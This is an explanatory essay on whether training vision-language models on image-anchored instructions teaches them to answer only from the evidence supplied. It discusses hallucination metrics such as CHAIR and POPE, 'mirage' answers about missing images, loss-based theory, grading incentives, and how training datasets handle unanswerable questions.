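# Do image-anchored instructions teach models to answer only from the evidence given?

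## What image-anchored instructions are, and what restraint would look like

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read scanned forms, answer questions about charts and draft reports on medical scans. Developers train them partly on image-anchored instructions, which are examples made of an image, a request about it and an answer that a person could check against the image. A text-only instruction such as "explain photosynthesis" comes with no such evidence, so the model has to answer from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever its weights have stored. Training on image-anchored instructions might therefore give a model a broad habit of saying only what the evidence supports, or it might have a narrower effect, such as making the model name fewer objects that are not in the image.

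### How the models work and how developers train them

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which is about the simplest version. Its encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors, Z_v. The connector is a single matrix W, which converts these features into vectors H_v = W · Z_v with the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The language model can then process the picture and question as one sequence, and it produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nothing in this design gives the picture priority over the words. If the picture is missing, the sequence is shorter, but the model still predicts the next token.

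Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained the connector on about 595,000 pairs of images and captions, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then fine-tuned the connector and the language model together on 158,000 image-anchored instructions, a step called visual instruction tuning.

One of the 158,000 concerns a photo of an underground garage, where several people stand around a black car with suitcases and backpacks. The request is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the target answer is "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)." Two more questions follow about the same photo. One asks where the vehicle is, and the answer places it in an underground parking area, "likely in a public garage". The other asks what the people are doing, and the answer is that they are trying to fit their luggage into the SUV, "likely preparing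 for a trip". For every such answer, training raises the probability

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{instruct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{instruct,<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

Here X_v is the image, X_instruct the questions, X_a the answers and x_i the token that the model, with weights θ, predicts next. The loss includes only the answer tokens. Anyone with the photo can check that the vehicle is black. The trip is an inference, marked by the word "likely". None of the three questions has "the photo does not show that" as its right answer.

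Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models still follow this recipe, combining an encoder, a connector and a language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The connector is now a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token. The Qwen team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all the parts together on about a trillion. *GroundAnything* (2026) follows the same order and likewise computes the loss on the assistant's answers only when an example includes an image. Some newer systems fit the description of vision added to a finished text model less well. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as having learned natively from interleaved text, images and video.

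### Four demands on a model

Evidential restraint means asserting what the supplied evidence supports, and saying so when the evidence does not settle the question. For a vision-language model it comes to four demands:

- Do not assert what the image contradicts.
- Do not assert what the image leaves open.
- Decline when the image is missing or is the wrong one.
- Do the same when the evidence is a document.

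The usual tests for hallucination cover only one part of restraint, which is not contradicting the image. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of hallucination using a photo of a chest of drawers. They call a caption that puts a mirror on top of the chest an intrinsic hallucination, because the photo shows no mirror there. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is an extrinsic hallucination, because the photo can neither confirm nor rule out the letters. They note that extrinsic claims are sometimes true and even helpful. However, even a correct guess about the letters would breach restraint, because the photo doesn't support it.

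*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) uses a picnic photo to help sort the questions that an image leaves open. If asked "Is there lemonade in the pitcher with the red lid?" or "What are the people talking about?", the best reply, Davis suggests, is that it is not possible to tell. If asked "What color is the horse?", a good answer corrects the questioner, because the picture has no horse. If the picture is too poor to make out, the reply should say that there is a problem with the picture. Abstention, declining to answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient, thus takes several forms, and a stock "I don't know" would suit only some of them.

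*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes or relies on an image the model never received, with no sign that anything is wrong. It reports that mirages are common in leading models, and distinguishes them from hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to a real input. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, extend the idea to counterfactual images by keeping the question fixed and replacing the right image with a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, or a wrong one of another kind. They have in mind everyday cases such as a misrouted scan or an out-of-date screenshot.

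The demand about documents applies to retrieval-grounded generation, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, or agreement with the source supplied, from factuality, or agreement with the world. A model that ignores a document and answers correctly from what it learned in training is factual without being faithful. Restraint about pictures may not carry over to text unchanged. Davis points out that a paragraph has no counterpart to blur or an obstructed view, and that a sentence can state whether someone has perfect pitch, which hardly any photo could indicate.

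### The kettle and the cups

Suppose a photo shows a kitchen counter with a kettle and two lidded cups. A user asks three questions about it, then repeats the third question after the photo has failed to load, and again with a short written note in the photo's place.

| Evidence supplied | Question | Answer the evidence supports | Answer of a fluent guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Is there a kettle? | Yes | Yes |
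| Photo | Is there a toaster? | No | No |
| Photo | What is in the cups? | The lids are on, so the photo does not show it | Tea |
| None; the photo failed to load | What is in the cups? | No photo came through | Tea |
| Note: "Kettle and two cups with lids, on the counter" | What is in the cups? | The note has nothing about the contents | Tea |

The guesser in the last column gets both questions about objects right and fails everything else. Its answer "tea" is reasonable given the kettle in the photo. Without the photo, the model would have only a language prior, meaning the answer it expects from the wording of the question alone. If the cups do hold tea, someone who marked the answers against the real cups would give this model five out of five.

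A plain "No" to the toaster question is correct only if the question is about what the photo shows. The kitchen could still have a toaster just out of frame.

A model could satisfy all four demands by refusing every question, so a test of restraint also needs questions that the evidence does settle, such as the one about the kettle. If the note read "Tea in the left cup", the supported answer would be that the left cup holds tea and that there is no information about the right. Refusing to answer at all would be a false abstention, meaning that the model declined a question that the evidence settled, or in this case half settled. Wrong photos need similar care. If the system mistakenly supplied a photo of another kitchen with two open mugs of coffee, "coffee" would be a reasonable reply, because nothing in the input would reveal the mistake. Ahmed and colleagues checked their mismatched training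 pairs for this problem and found 2 plausible cases among 3,000.

### What CHAIR and POPE measure

Two measures dominate research on object hallucination, which is the naming of objects that are not in the image. CHAIR comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, who noticed that standard captioning scores could favour a caption with an invented bench over one without it. It has a version for objects and a version for whole captions:

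$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower scores are better on both metrics. The caption with the bench described a woman sitting on it while talking on a cell phone. It names three objects, one of which is absent from the photo, so its CHAIR_i is 1/3 and it counts as a failure under CHAIR_s. To automate the count, Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to the 80 kinds of object that annotators had labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photos. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to "person". An object counts as present if it appears in either the photo's labels or its human-written captions.

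The restriction to MSCOCO's 80 categories matters for the kettle example because they include cups and toasters but neither kettles nor tea. The caption "a kettle and two cups of tea next to a toaster" gets a CHAIR_i of 1/2, since the cups are right and the toaster is wrong. Without the toaster, it would get a perfect zero even though it still mentions tea. String matching causes other errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy an afternoon. "People" counts as a hallucination there, but a second person invented next to a real one would not be counted. CHAIR also ignores real objects that a caption omits, as *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) points out, so a model can lower its score by saying less.

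POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, replaces captions with direct questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 500 MSCOCO photos and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, by how common they are across the collection, or by how often they appear together with objects that are in the photo. The last method, which they call adversarial, is the hardest. An example would be a question about a toaster when the photo shows a kettle but no toaster. Each method yields 3,000 questions.

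Li and colleagues' main score is F1. With "yes" as the positive answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where precision P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and recall R is the share of present objects to which it answers "yes". They also report the "yes" rate, the share of all questions to which the model answers "yes". On a balanced set it should be near 50%. A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, which looks respectable until one sees the "yes" rate of 100%. One of the five models they tested, MultiModal-GPT, had exactly these figures on the two harder sets.

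LLaVA's "yes" rate also weakens the POPE paper's argument that POPE is stable. Across four wordings of the prompt, LLaVA's CHAIR_i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, while its F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. But LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in the paper's main tests, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7% under any wording.

Newer models have mostly lost this bias. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models, which answered "yes" between 39% and 65% of the time. It also rechecked POPE's labels and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The corrections changed the ranking of models by F1. Many of these models get over 90% right both on questions whose answer is "yes" and on those whose answer is "no", so POPE can show little further improvement.

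Both measures test whether a model contradicts the image, and only about which objects are present. CHAIR covers questions the image leaves open only incidentally. If a caption put a spoon inside one of the lidded cups, CHAIR would count it as a hallucination because no annotator had labelled a spoon, but the score would not distinguish this from a caption that wrongly described a spoon in plain view. POPE cannot measure restraint about open questions, since the right answer to each of its questions is "yes" or "no" and "I can't tell" never earns a point. Neither measure removes the image or replaces it with a document. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) warns that because such metrics cover different outputs, a gain on one "should not be advertised as universal faithfulness".

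Fewer researchers report tests of the other demands. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) includes questions that do not fit the image. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a version of that benchmark that pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable variant. A model earns credit only if it answers the first and abstains on the second, so it cannot succeed by refusing every question. For text, *Dr. No* uses AbstentionBench, which also pairs answerable questions with unanswerable variants.

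### Three possible answers

Visual instruction tuning may teach restraint. The right answer to an image-anchored instruction depends on the image, so training encourages the model to use the image, and this habit might extend to other kinds of evidence. A model with that broader habit would give the supported answer in every row of the kettle table, including the row with the note.

The training may instead only reduce hallucination. The model would get better at matching the word "toaster" to the look of a toaster, but its answers about the cups would not change.

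The training might instead teach models to guess confidently. Davis observes that a system trained only on questions that have answers will always give one, because answering was correct in every example. LLaVA's data tend to fit this pattern, because Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the conversations and told it to leave out any question that couldn't be answered confidently. But in one of the sample conversations they supplied as a guide, the answer is that a skier is probably going cross-country rather than downhill, though it's impossible to be sure from the photo.

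All three accounts are consistent with a better score on the toaster question after training, but they make different predictions about the cups. If training teaches restraint, the model should answer "tea" less often than before. If training only reduces hallucination, the model should answer "tea" about as often as before, and if it teaches confident guessing, the model should do so more often.

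## What the training objective rewards, in theory

All three accounts make claims about what training rewards, which the loss defines precisely in visual instruction tuning. Ahmed and colleagues analyse this loss to explain mirages. They argue that ignoring the image raises the loss only slightly when the answers are predictable, and that the loss doesn't constrain how a model answers when the image is missing or wrong. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech make a separate argument about how developers grade models.

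### What ignoring the image costs

For each answer in the training data, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if the probability was 1/4, and 0 if it was 1.

Suppose the data contain many photos of bananas, each with the question "What colour is the banana?" The answer is "yellow" for 90% of the photos and "green" for the other 10%. A model that cannot see the photos does best by giving "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" a probability of 0.1. Its average loss is then

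$$H(A \mid Q) = 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

This quantity is the conditional entropy of the answer A given the question Q, or how uncertain the answer remains to someone who knows only the question. H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also sees the image V. For the bananas it is zero, because every photo shows the colour. The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds for someone who already knows the question:

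$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) applies the same definition to a single token. In the answer "The banana is yellow", the first three words are almost certain given the question, so nearly all of the 0.47 bits come from "yellow".

Ahmed and colleagues count a model as ignoring the image if its answer probabilities stay the same whichever image accompanies the question. Their Proposition 1 is that the best such model loses exactly I(A; V | Q) more than the best model that uses the image. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any true frequencies p and any model probabilities r:

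$$\mathbb{E}[-\log r(A)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far r is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. A blind banana model that gave each colour a probability of 1/2, for example, would lose 1 bit on average. No blind model can avoid 0.47 of that, and the other 0.53 comes from having the frequencies wrong. The proposition follows in three steps:

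1. A model that uses the image can match the true frequencies for each pair of question and image. Its lowest possible loss is therefore H(A | Q, V).
2. A model that ignores the image can at best match the frequencies for each question, so its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q).
3. Subtracting the first from the second leaves I(A; V | Q).

Ignoring the photo therefore adds 0.47 bits of loss per banana question. It would add 2 bits per question about mugs that are red, blue, white or black equally often, and 1 bit per yes-or-no question about a toaster if each answer is right half the time. The more predictable the answers, the less the objective rewards using the photo. Since the loss is averaged over the whole dataset, a model could use the photo for mugs but answer "yellow" by default for bananas, and ignoring the photo would raise its loss only on the banana questions.

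Proposition 1 proves less than it may seem to. Ignoring the image raises the loss unless the image adds no information, so the model with the lowest loss uses the image whenever it adds some. Ahmed and colleagues define a "mirage solution" as a model that ignores the image and comes within a small ε of the minimum loss. The blind banana model qualifies only if ε is at least 0.47 bits, and the proof does not specify ε.

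Their larger claim, that training tends to favour models that ignore the image, needs an account of how training proceeds. They hypothesise that the language model is already so well trained on text that it predicts most answers from the start, leaving little error for the visual side to learn from. They acknowledge in their appendix that the proposition "does not show that the optimiser selects" a model that ignores the image. The proposition also assumes a model flexible enough to match any pattern, and it compares average losses over the whole population of examples, which a finite training set only approximates. They do not measure I(A; V | Q) on real data. They report how much accuracy several models gained from the image, from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten domains, and note that this is not an estimate of I(A; V | Q).

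### What the loss leaves open

In ordinary image-anchored data, every question comes with an image it is about. *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* (2020) observed that models trained on such data never have to judge whether an image is relevant, and proposed training them on equal numbers of matched and mismatched question-image pairs. Ahmed and colleagues build on this point in Proposition 2, which combines a proved result with an assumption.

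They prove that the loss does not depend on how a model answers when the image is missing or wrong, because the loss is an average over the training examples and none of them has a missing or wrong image. Two models that agree on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree on every blank image. For example, when the kitchen photo fails to load, one could reply that no photo came through and the other could reply "tea".

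The model must still produce some answer. Ahmed and colleagues assume that it fills the gap by averaging over the images it considers likely for the question:

$$P(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \sum_{v} w(v \mid q) \cdot P(a \mid q, v)$$

The sum runs over possible images v, and the weights w(v | q) represent how likely each one is under the model, given the question q. If the weights concentrate on one typical image, the model answers as if it had been given that image, so it confidently answers "yellow" to the banana question. According to the paper, images enter collections because they show something noteworthy. The imagined image would then tend to be noteworthy too, which would explain why mirages about medical scans lean towards alarming findings.

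The evidence for this assumption is thin. If the model's expectations match the training photos, the formula gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, the same as the best blind model gives without imagining anything. Answers alone therefore can't always show whether a model has filled in an image. Asadi and colleagues observed that models without an image often describe one from which their chosen answer would follow. That fits the assumption, but it would also fit a model that chooses an answer first and then describes an image to match. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that some mirages involve a false image inside the model and others come straight from the text, but leaves causal tests to future work.

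Research on much simpler networks suggests an alternative to the assumption. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text classifiers on eight datasets and then gave them increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended to move towards the best constant prediction, the one that minimises training loss without using the input. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed terms dominate the output. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. If a vision-language model behaved similarly when given a blank photo, its answer would depend only on the question, and it would say "yellow" without treating the photo as if it showed a banana.

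A model can learn to abstain by default when inputs are unfamiliar. In one of their set-ups, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess would earn 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average, so the best single choice for all inputs is to abstain. Networks trained this way moved towards abstaining as the inputs became less familiar. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models, whose hallucinated answers tend to resemble the ones that fine-tuning paired with material the model did not know. Pairing that material with "I don't know" instead could therefore change how the model responds to unfamiliar questions.

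Ahmed and colleagues prove that the loss leaves behaviour on missing evidence undetermined. This is a weaker claim than saying the loss teaches guessing, and it is compatible with any of the three accounts. In practice, training may still favour one behaviour. In one of their experiments, further training only on correctly matched images made mirages far more common. But the proposition does not predict that result, since a model that declined to answer whenever the image was blank would have fitted the same training examples equally well.

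The gap also affects how researchers measure language priors. *BTS* (2026) removes the image tokens from the prompt, runs the same network again, and treats the resulting probabilities as an estimate of the model's language prior. This adds only one text-only pass per token. But training with the image-anchored loss never included prompts without images, so the estimate may differ from the answer frequencies p(a | q) in Proposition 1.

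### A loss that separates the two models

Theorem 1 of Ahmed and colleagues concerns an extra loss that developers could add. For each question, the model receives the right image and several wrong ones, K in all. Each image gets a score, which is how much it raises the probability of the right answer compared with no image:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q, v)}{P(a \mid q, \text{no image})}$$

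The extra loss is low when the right image scores well above the others. A model that ignores the image gives all K images the same score, so it can only pick at random, and its extra loss is log K. A model that uses the image does better whenever the image adds information. According to the theorem, no model that ignores the image can minimise the standard loss plus any positive multiple λ of the extra loss.

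By Proposition 1, however, no such model minimises the standard loss alone either, as long as I(A; V | Q) is above zero. The extra loss only widens an existing gap. Another part of the theorem shows that no model can bring the extra loss more than I(A; V | Q) below log K, so that loss adds at most λ · I(A; V | Q) to the gap.

With λ = 1 and K = 2, the model compares the right banana photo with one chosen at random. The two bananas have the same colour 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and when they do, even a model that sees perfectly cannot tell which photo is right. Its average loss is 0.82 bits, against 1 bit for a model that ignores the photos. The extra loss therefore adds only 0.18 bits to the 0.47 bits a model gains from using the photo under the standard loss. For the four colours of mug, it adds 0.75 bits to the 2 bits. Like the standard loss, it rewards using the photo least where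 the answers are most predictable.

The extra loss also doesn't solve the missing-image problem in Proposition 2. The no-image term is the same for all K images and cancels out when the loss compares them, so training never adjusts it. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly on the extra loss, updating only the connector. On 64 questions from the training pool, the share for which the right image scored highest rose from 75% to 94%, but the mirage rate on missing and wrong images fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. The model got better at telling the right image from the wrong ones but still usually answered without it. The training method Ahmed and colleagues recommend uses a different contrast, which the theorem does not cover, and then adds examples in which the image is blank or wrong and the reply declines to answer.

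The theorem's last part covers a filter that lets a model answer only when a score for the image passes a threshold. The mirage rate is then at most the rate at which blank and unrelated images get past the filter. This bound does not apply to the filter that Ahmed and colleagues built, because they set its threshold differently.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the argument about grading in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses L points and the model is right with probability p, guessing has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is higher than the zero for abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows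 the result for a model that is 30% sure of its answer.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 30% guess | Score for "I don't know" | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. POPE, the test of object hallucination, also gives none. They point out that the argument holds for models that search documents too, because a test without penalties still rewards a guess when the search is inconclusive. Such a test must also reward a guess when a photo fails to load.

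A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on text questions. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice each and abstained whenever the two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, which most leaderboards would treat as a worse result. But when each error lost a point, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. Stating a penalty in the prompt made the models abstain more, but not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no second answer to check against, all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

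*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward text models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in the larger models.

Grading differs from the training loss, though. Grading affects a model when developers reward its own answers or choose between models by their scores. The loss in visual instruction tuning scores the probabilities that a model gives to answers someone has already written. It rewards matching those answers, including any that decline to answer, and does not favour guessing as such. A model that put all its probability on "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana would have an infinite loss on the first example where the written answer was "green".

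In the questions about lidded cups, the photo is present but doesn't show the contents. Proposition 2 does not apply if the training data contain such questions. Suppose that 80% of the answers to them were "tea" and 20% were that the photo doesn't show the contents. The model with the lowest loss would give "tea" a probability of 0.8, and if it always produced its most likely answer, it would say "tea" every time. If the proportions were reversed and the loss stayed the same, it would always say that it can't tell.

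## What the datasets contain

The balance of "tea" and "can't tell" replies in the training data may decide what a model says about the lidded cups, so it makes sense to count them. Many developers publish their datasets, or at least the prompts and filters that produced them. "Can't tell" replies are rare, partly because developers have removed them.

### A writer that never saw the photos

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 158,000 instructions without seeing the photos, because the version that Liu and colleagues used accepted only text. They gave it human-written captions and lists of labelled objects with their positions. For the 58,000 conversations, they supplied five sentences about each photo, told GPT-4 "you are seeing a single image" and asked it to answer as if it were. They banned questions without a confident answer, but GPT-4 could still ask about things that a viewer would see in the photo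 or could confidently say were absent.

For the kitchen photo, this rule would allow the questions about the kettle and the toaster but not the one about the cups. It keeps confident denials. In one sample conversation, for instance, the answer to a question about other skiers is that the photo shows only one person. The rule removes questions to which the right reply is that the photo doesn't show the answer. A few of these may remain, since another sample answer hedges about the type of skiing. If none do, the training loss constrains answers to such questions no more than it constrains answers about missing images.

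Some of the other instructions go well beyond what the photos show. Another 77,000, nearly half the total, ask for what Liu and colleagues call complex reasoning. For the photo of the underground garage, the question is what challenges the people face, and the answer discusses the passengers' comfort and the driver's view. A detailed description of the same photo states that the people are packing "for a trip", which was only a likely explanation in the conversation. The trip comes from one of the captions, and the caption's writer was presumably guessing as well.

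GPT-4 could not check its answers against the photos, so many are wrong. Yu, Li and colleagues estimated in *HalluciDoctor* that 28.1% of sentences in LLaVA's data mention an object that is not in the photo, 36.0% get a relation between objects wrong and 33.7% get an attribute such as colour wrong. In one example, the answer adds traffic lights to a park that has none. These figures are rough because the object detector and image-text matching model used to check the sentences both make mistakes. *To See is to Believe* (2023) also found incorrect answers in LLaVA's data, and replaced the text-only GPT-4 with GPT-4V, which accepts images. That should reduce false statements, but the data will only include questions such as what is in a cup if GPT-4V writes them.

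### Filters that treat "unanswerable" as an error

Later developers sometimes deleted such replies after a model had written them. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) describes Docmatix, a collection of questions and answers about scanned documents from the AI company Hugging Face. A small language model wrote the pairs from the text of 1.3 million PDF files. The developers then discarded 15% of the pairs as incorrect, using one rule that detected computer code and another that removed any answer containing the word "unanswerable". The second rule accounts for only part of that 15%. It would remove false abstentions, but also correct answers, such as a report that an invoice gives no due date. The 9.5 million remaining pairs supplied about a tenth of the answer tokens used to fine-tune Idefics3, Hugging Face's vision-language model.

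*UniDoc* (2025) uses a more discriminating filter, prompting a model to label a question "unsolvable" if it needs information that the images don't contain, is too vague or calls for an opinion. The model must also explain briefly why the question can't be answered from the images. With little editing, that explanation could serve as a target answer for training models to decline such questions.

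### The doubts of human annotators

VQAv2 is a widely used dataset with 443,757 training questions about everyday photos. People wrote both the questions and the answers. Ten annotators answered each question, and they often disagreed. When asked "Is the bird female?", six said yes, two said no, one said maybe and one didn't know. A developer who keeps only the most common answer will train a model to say "yes" with no record of the annotators' doubt.

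In *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to recover these doubts by searching the ten answers to each question for phrases such as "not sure". They kept a question if at least one answer contained such a phrase. This gave 13,807 training questions, about 3% of the total, and 6,624 validation questions. They sorted the questions into four slightly overlapping categories.

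| Category | Phrases searched for | Training questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False question | none | 5,671 | Where is the shower curtain? (there isn't one) |
| Unanswerable | unknown, unanswerable, bad question, depends, ambiguous | 4,352 | What is his occupation? |
| Don't know | don't know | 2,870 | What city is this scene in? |
| Not sure | not sure, uncertain | 2,143 | What brand of clothes is he wearing? |

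GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then turned the annotators' short answers into full sentences, producing 27,614 answers in 11,123 training dialogues. They were not given the photos, and neither was the model that generated LLaVA's data.

One doubtful annotator in ten is a low threshold for selecting a question. The search phrases appear about 20,700 times in the training answers, or 1.5 times per selected question, so most annotators usually gave an ordinary answer. The prompt uses the bird question as an example, with "I don't know if the bird is female" as the model answer, although six people had said yes. If the plumage does show the bird's sex, that example teaches models to abstain when the photo contains the answer. The largest category has a different problem, which is that the photo can settle its questions. For example, the photo shows that the shower curtain in one question isn't there, so that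 question is more like the one about the toaster than the one about the cups.

Some answers also abstain and then guess. For a question about how quickly one could get to a food market, the target answer is "not sure", followed by the suggestion that it may take five minutes or one. The uncertainty is explicit, but the annotators who supplied the numbers had no way of knowing the travel time.

### Questions from people who could not see the photo

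VQAv2 has few open questions partly because the people who wrote its questions were looking at the photos. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected questions from blind people who had photographed something with a phone and asked a question about it aloud. They might ask for the expiry date on a package without knowing that the date was on the other side. The dataset has 31,173 questions, each with ten new answers from crowd workers. Workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the photo was too poor, or "unanswerable" if a usable photo didn't contain the answer.

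For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the workers chose one of these two replies. That share is about nine times as high as in VQAv2, even though the standard is much stricter than one answer in ten. Blurred and badly framed photos account for part of the difference, so the figure may not hold for sighted users. But Davis suggests that sighted people asking questions in daily life would mostly ask about things they could not easily tell by looking. If so, the usual way of collecting data leaves out many of the questions people have.

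### How much the image adds

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, scored training examples by how much each answer depends on the image, a measure they call visual information gain:

$$\text{VIG} = \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q) - \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q, I)$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is a model's average loss per token on the written answer A to question Q. The model receives a blurred image for the first term and the real image I for the second. A positive score means the real image made the answer easier to predict.

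In one example, the question is what can be seen on the floor near a red towel, and the answer is a white cat sitting next to its bowl. The matching photo gives a gain of 0.923, so it multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 2.5. The gain falls to 0.409 with a photo of a cat of another colour and to −0.520 with a photo of a dog. The score also works for single tokens. In LLaVA's data, one instance of "black" has a gain of 6.08, while "the" has 0.03.

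The score's average over a dataset resembles I(A; V | Q) in Ahmed and colleagues' theory, but the two match only if the model's probabilities are accurate both with and without the image. A model that performs poorly on blurred images could show a large gain even when the answer was predictable from the question.

Lee and Hwang ranked the roughly 625,000 image-anchored instructions for LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, and kept the 70% with the highest gain. They chose that cutoff themselves, so it doesn't show that the other 30% gains little. The differences between sources are more informative. They kept 98.4% of the examples from OCR-VQA and 92.6% from TextVQA, both of which require reading text in images, but only 44.2% from GQA, whose questions are about everyday scenes.

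The banana questions show why such a selection might help. If a model expects 90% of bananas to be yellow, a photo of a yellow banana adds only 0.15 bits of information, while a photo of a green one adds 3.32. Keeping the 70 questions out of 100 where the photo adds the most information would leave 60 yellow bananas and all 10 green ones. The best blind model's penalty for ignoring the photo would then rise from 0.47 to 0.59 bits per question.

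Lee and Hwang also limited the loss to tokens with a high gain. They compared the steps on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 using three measures: CHAIR_s; the share of hallucinated answers on MMHal, a set of open-ended questions; and accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

| Training data | CHAIR_s (lower is better) | MMHal hallucination rate (lower is better) | MMBench (higher is better) |
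|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 52.93 | 71.25 | 65.46 |
| Random 70% | 54.88 | 74.49 | 55.97 |
| 70% with highest gain | 50.23 | 68.14 | 57.56 |
| 70% with highest gain, high-gain tokens only | 49.10 | 61.82 | 66.33 |

The random subset did worse than the full data, so the improvement did not come from training on less data. Lee and Hwang write that selecting examples by gain, without selecting tokens, outperformed the full data on every benchmark in this comparison, but the MMBench score fell by almost eight points. In their main results, the complete method lowered CHAIR_s further, to 47.00, with an MMHal rate of 62.78. Accuracy on POPE rose slightly, from 87.08% to 87.47%. Three other models also hallucinated less after the same treatment, by 2 to 4 points on CHAIR_s.

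These gains concern image tasks, and a high score does not mean that the image supports the answer. If the written answer about the lidded cups were "tea", a kettle in the photo would probably make that answer more likely and give it a positive gain. Selecting by gain could then favour a guess that the photo only suggests.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Recent open collections include unanswerable questions, though in one of the largest they are a tiny fraction. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public sources into 24.3 million examples with 88.9 million question-and-answer turns. Of these turns, 27,614 come from the "I don't know" set of Cha and colleagues and 6,604 from VizWiz. Together, these two sources make up less than 0.04% of the turns, and some of their questions may be answerable. Another 155,269 turns come from LRV-Instruction, which includes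 requests with false premises. Other sources may contain scattered abstentions, so these figures are not a full count.

Wiedmann and colleagues had models rate every turn from 1 to 5 for how much the question depends on visual information and how well the image supports it. The second rating does not reliably identify unanswerable questions, since captions also scored low on it and a caption request can hardly be unanswerable. Dropping turns with low ratings generally did not improve the models they trained. This differs from Lee and Hwang's result, perhaps because the rating of visual dependence was based on the question's wording, whereas visual information gain measures the image's effect on the loss. The tests also differed, as Wiedmann and colleagues used 11 general benchmarks, none designed to measure hallucination.

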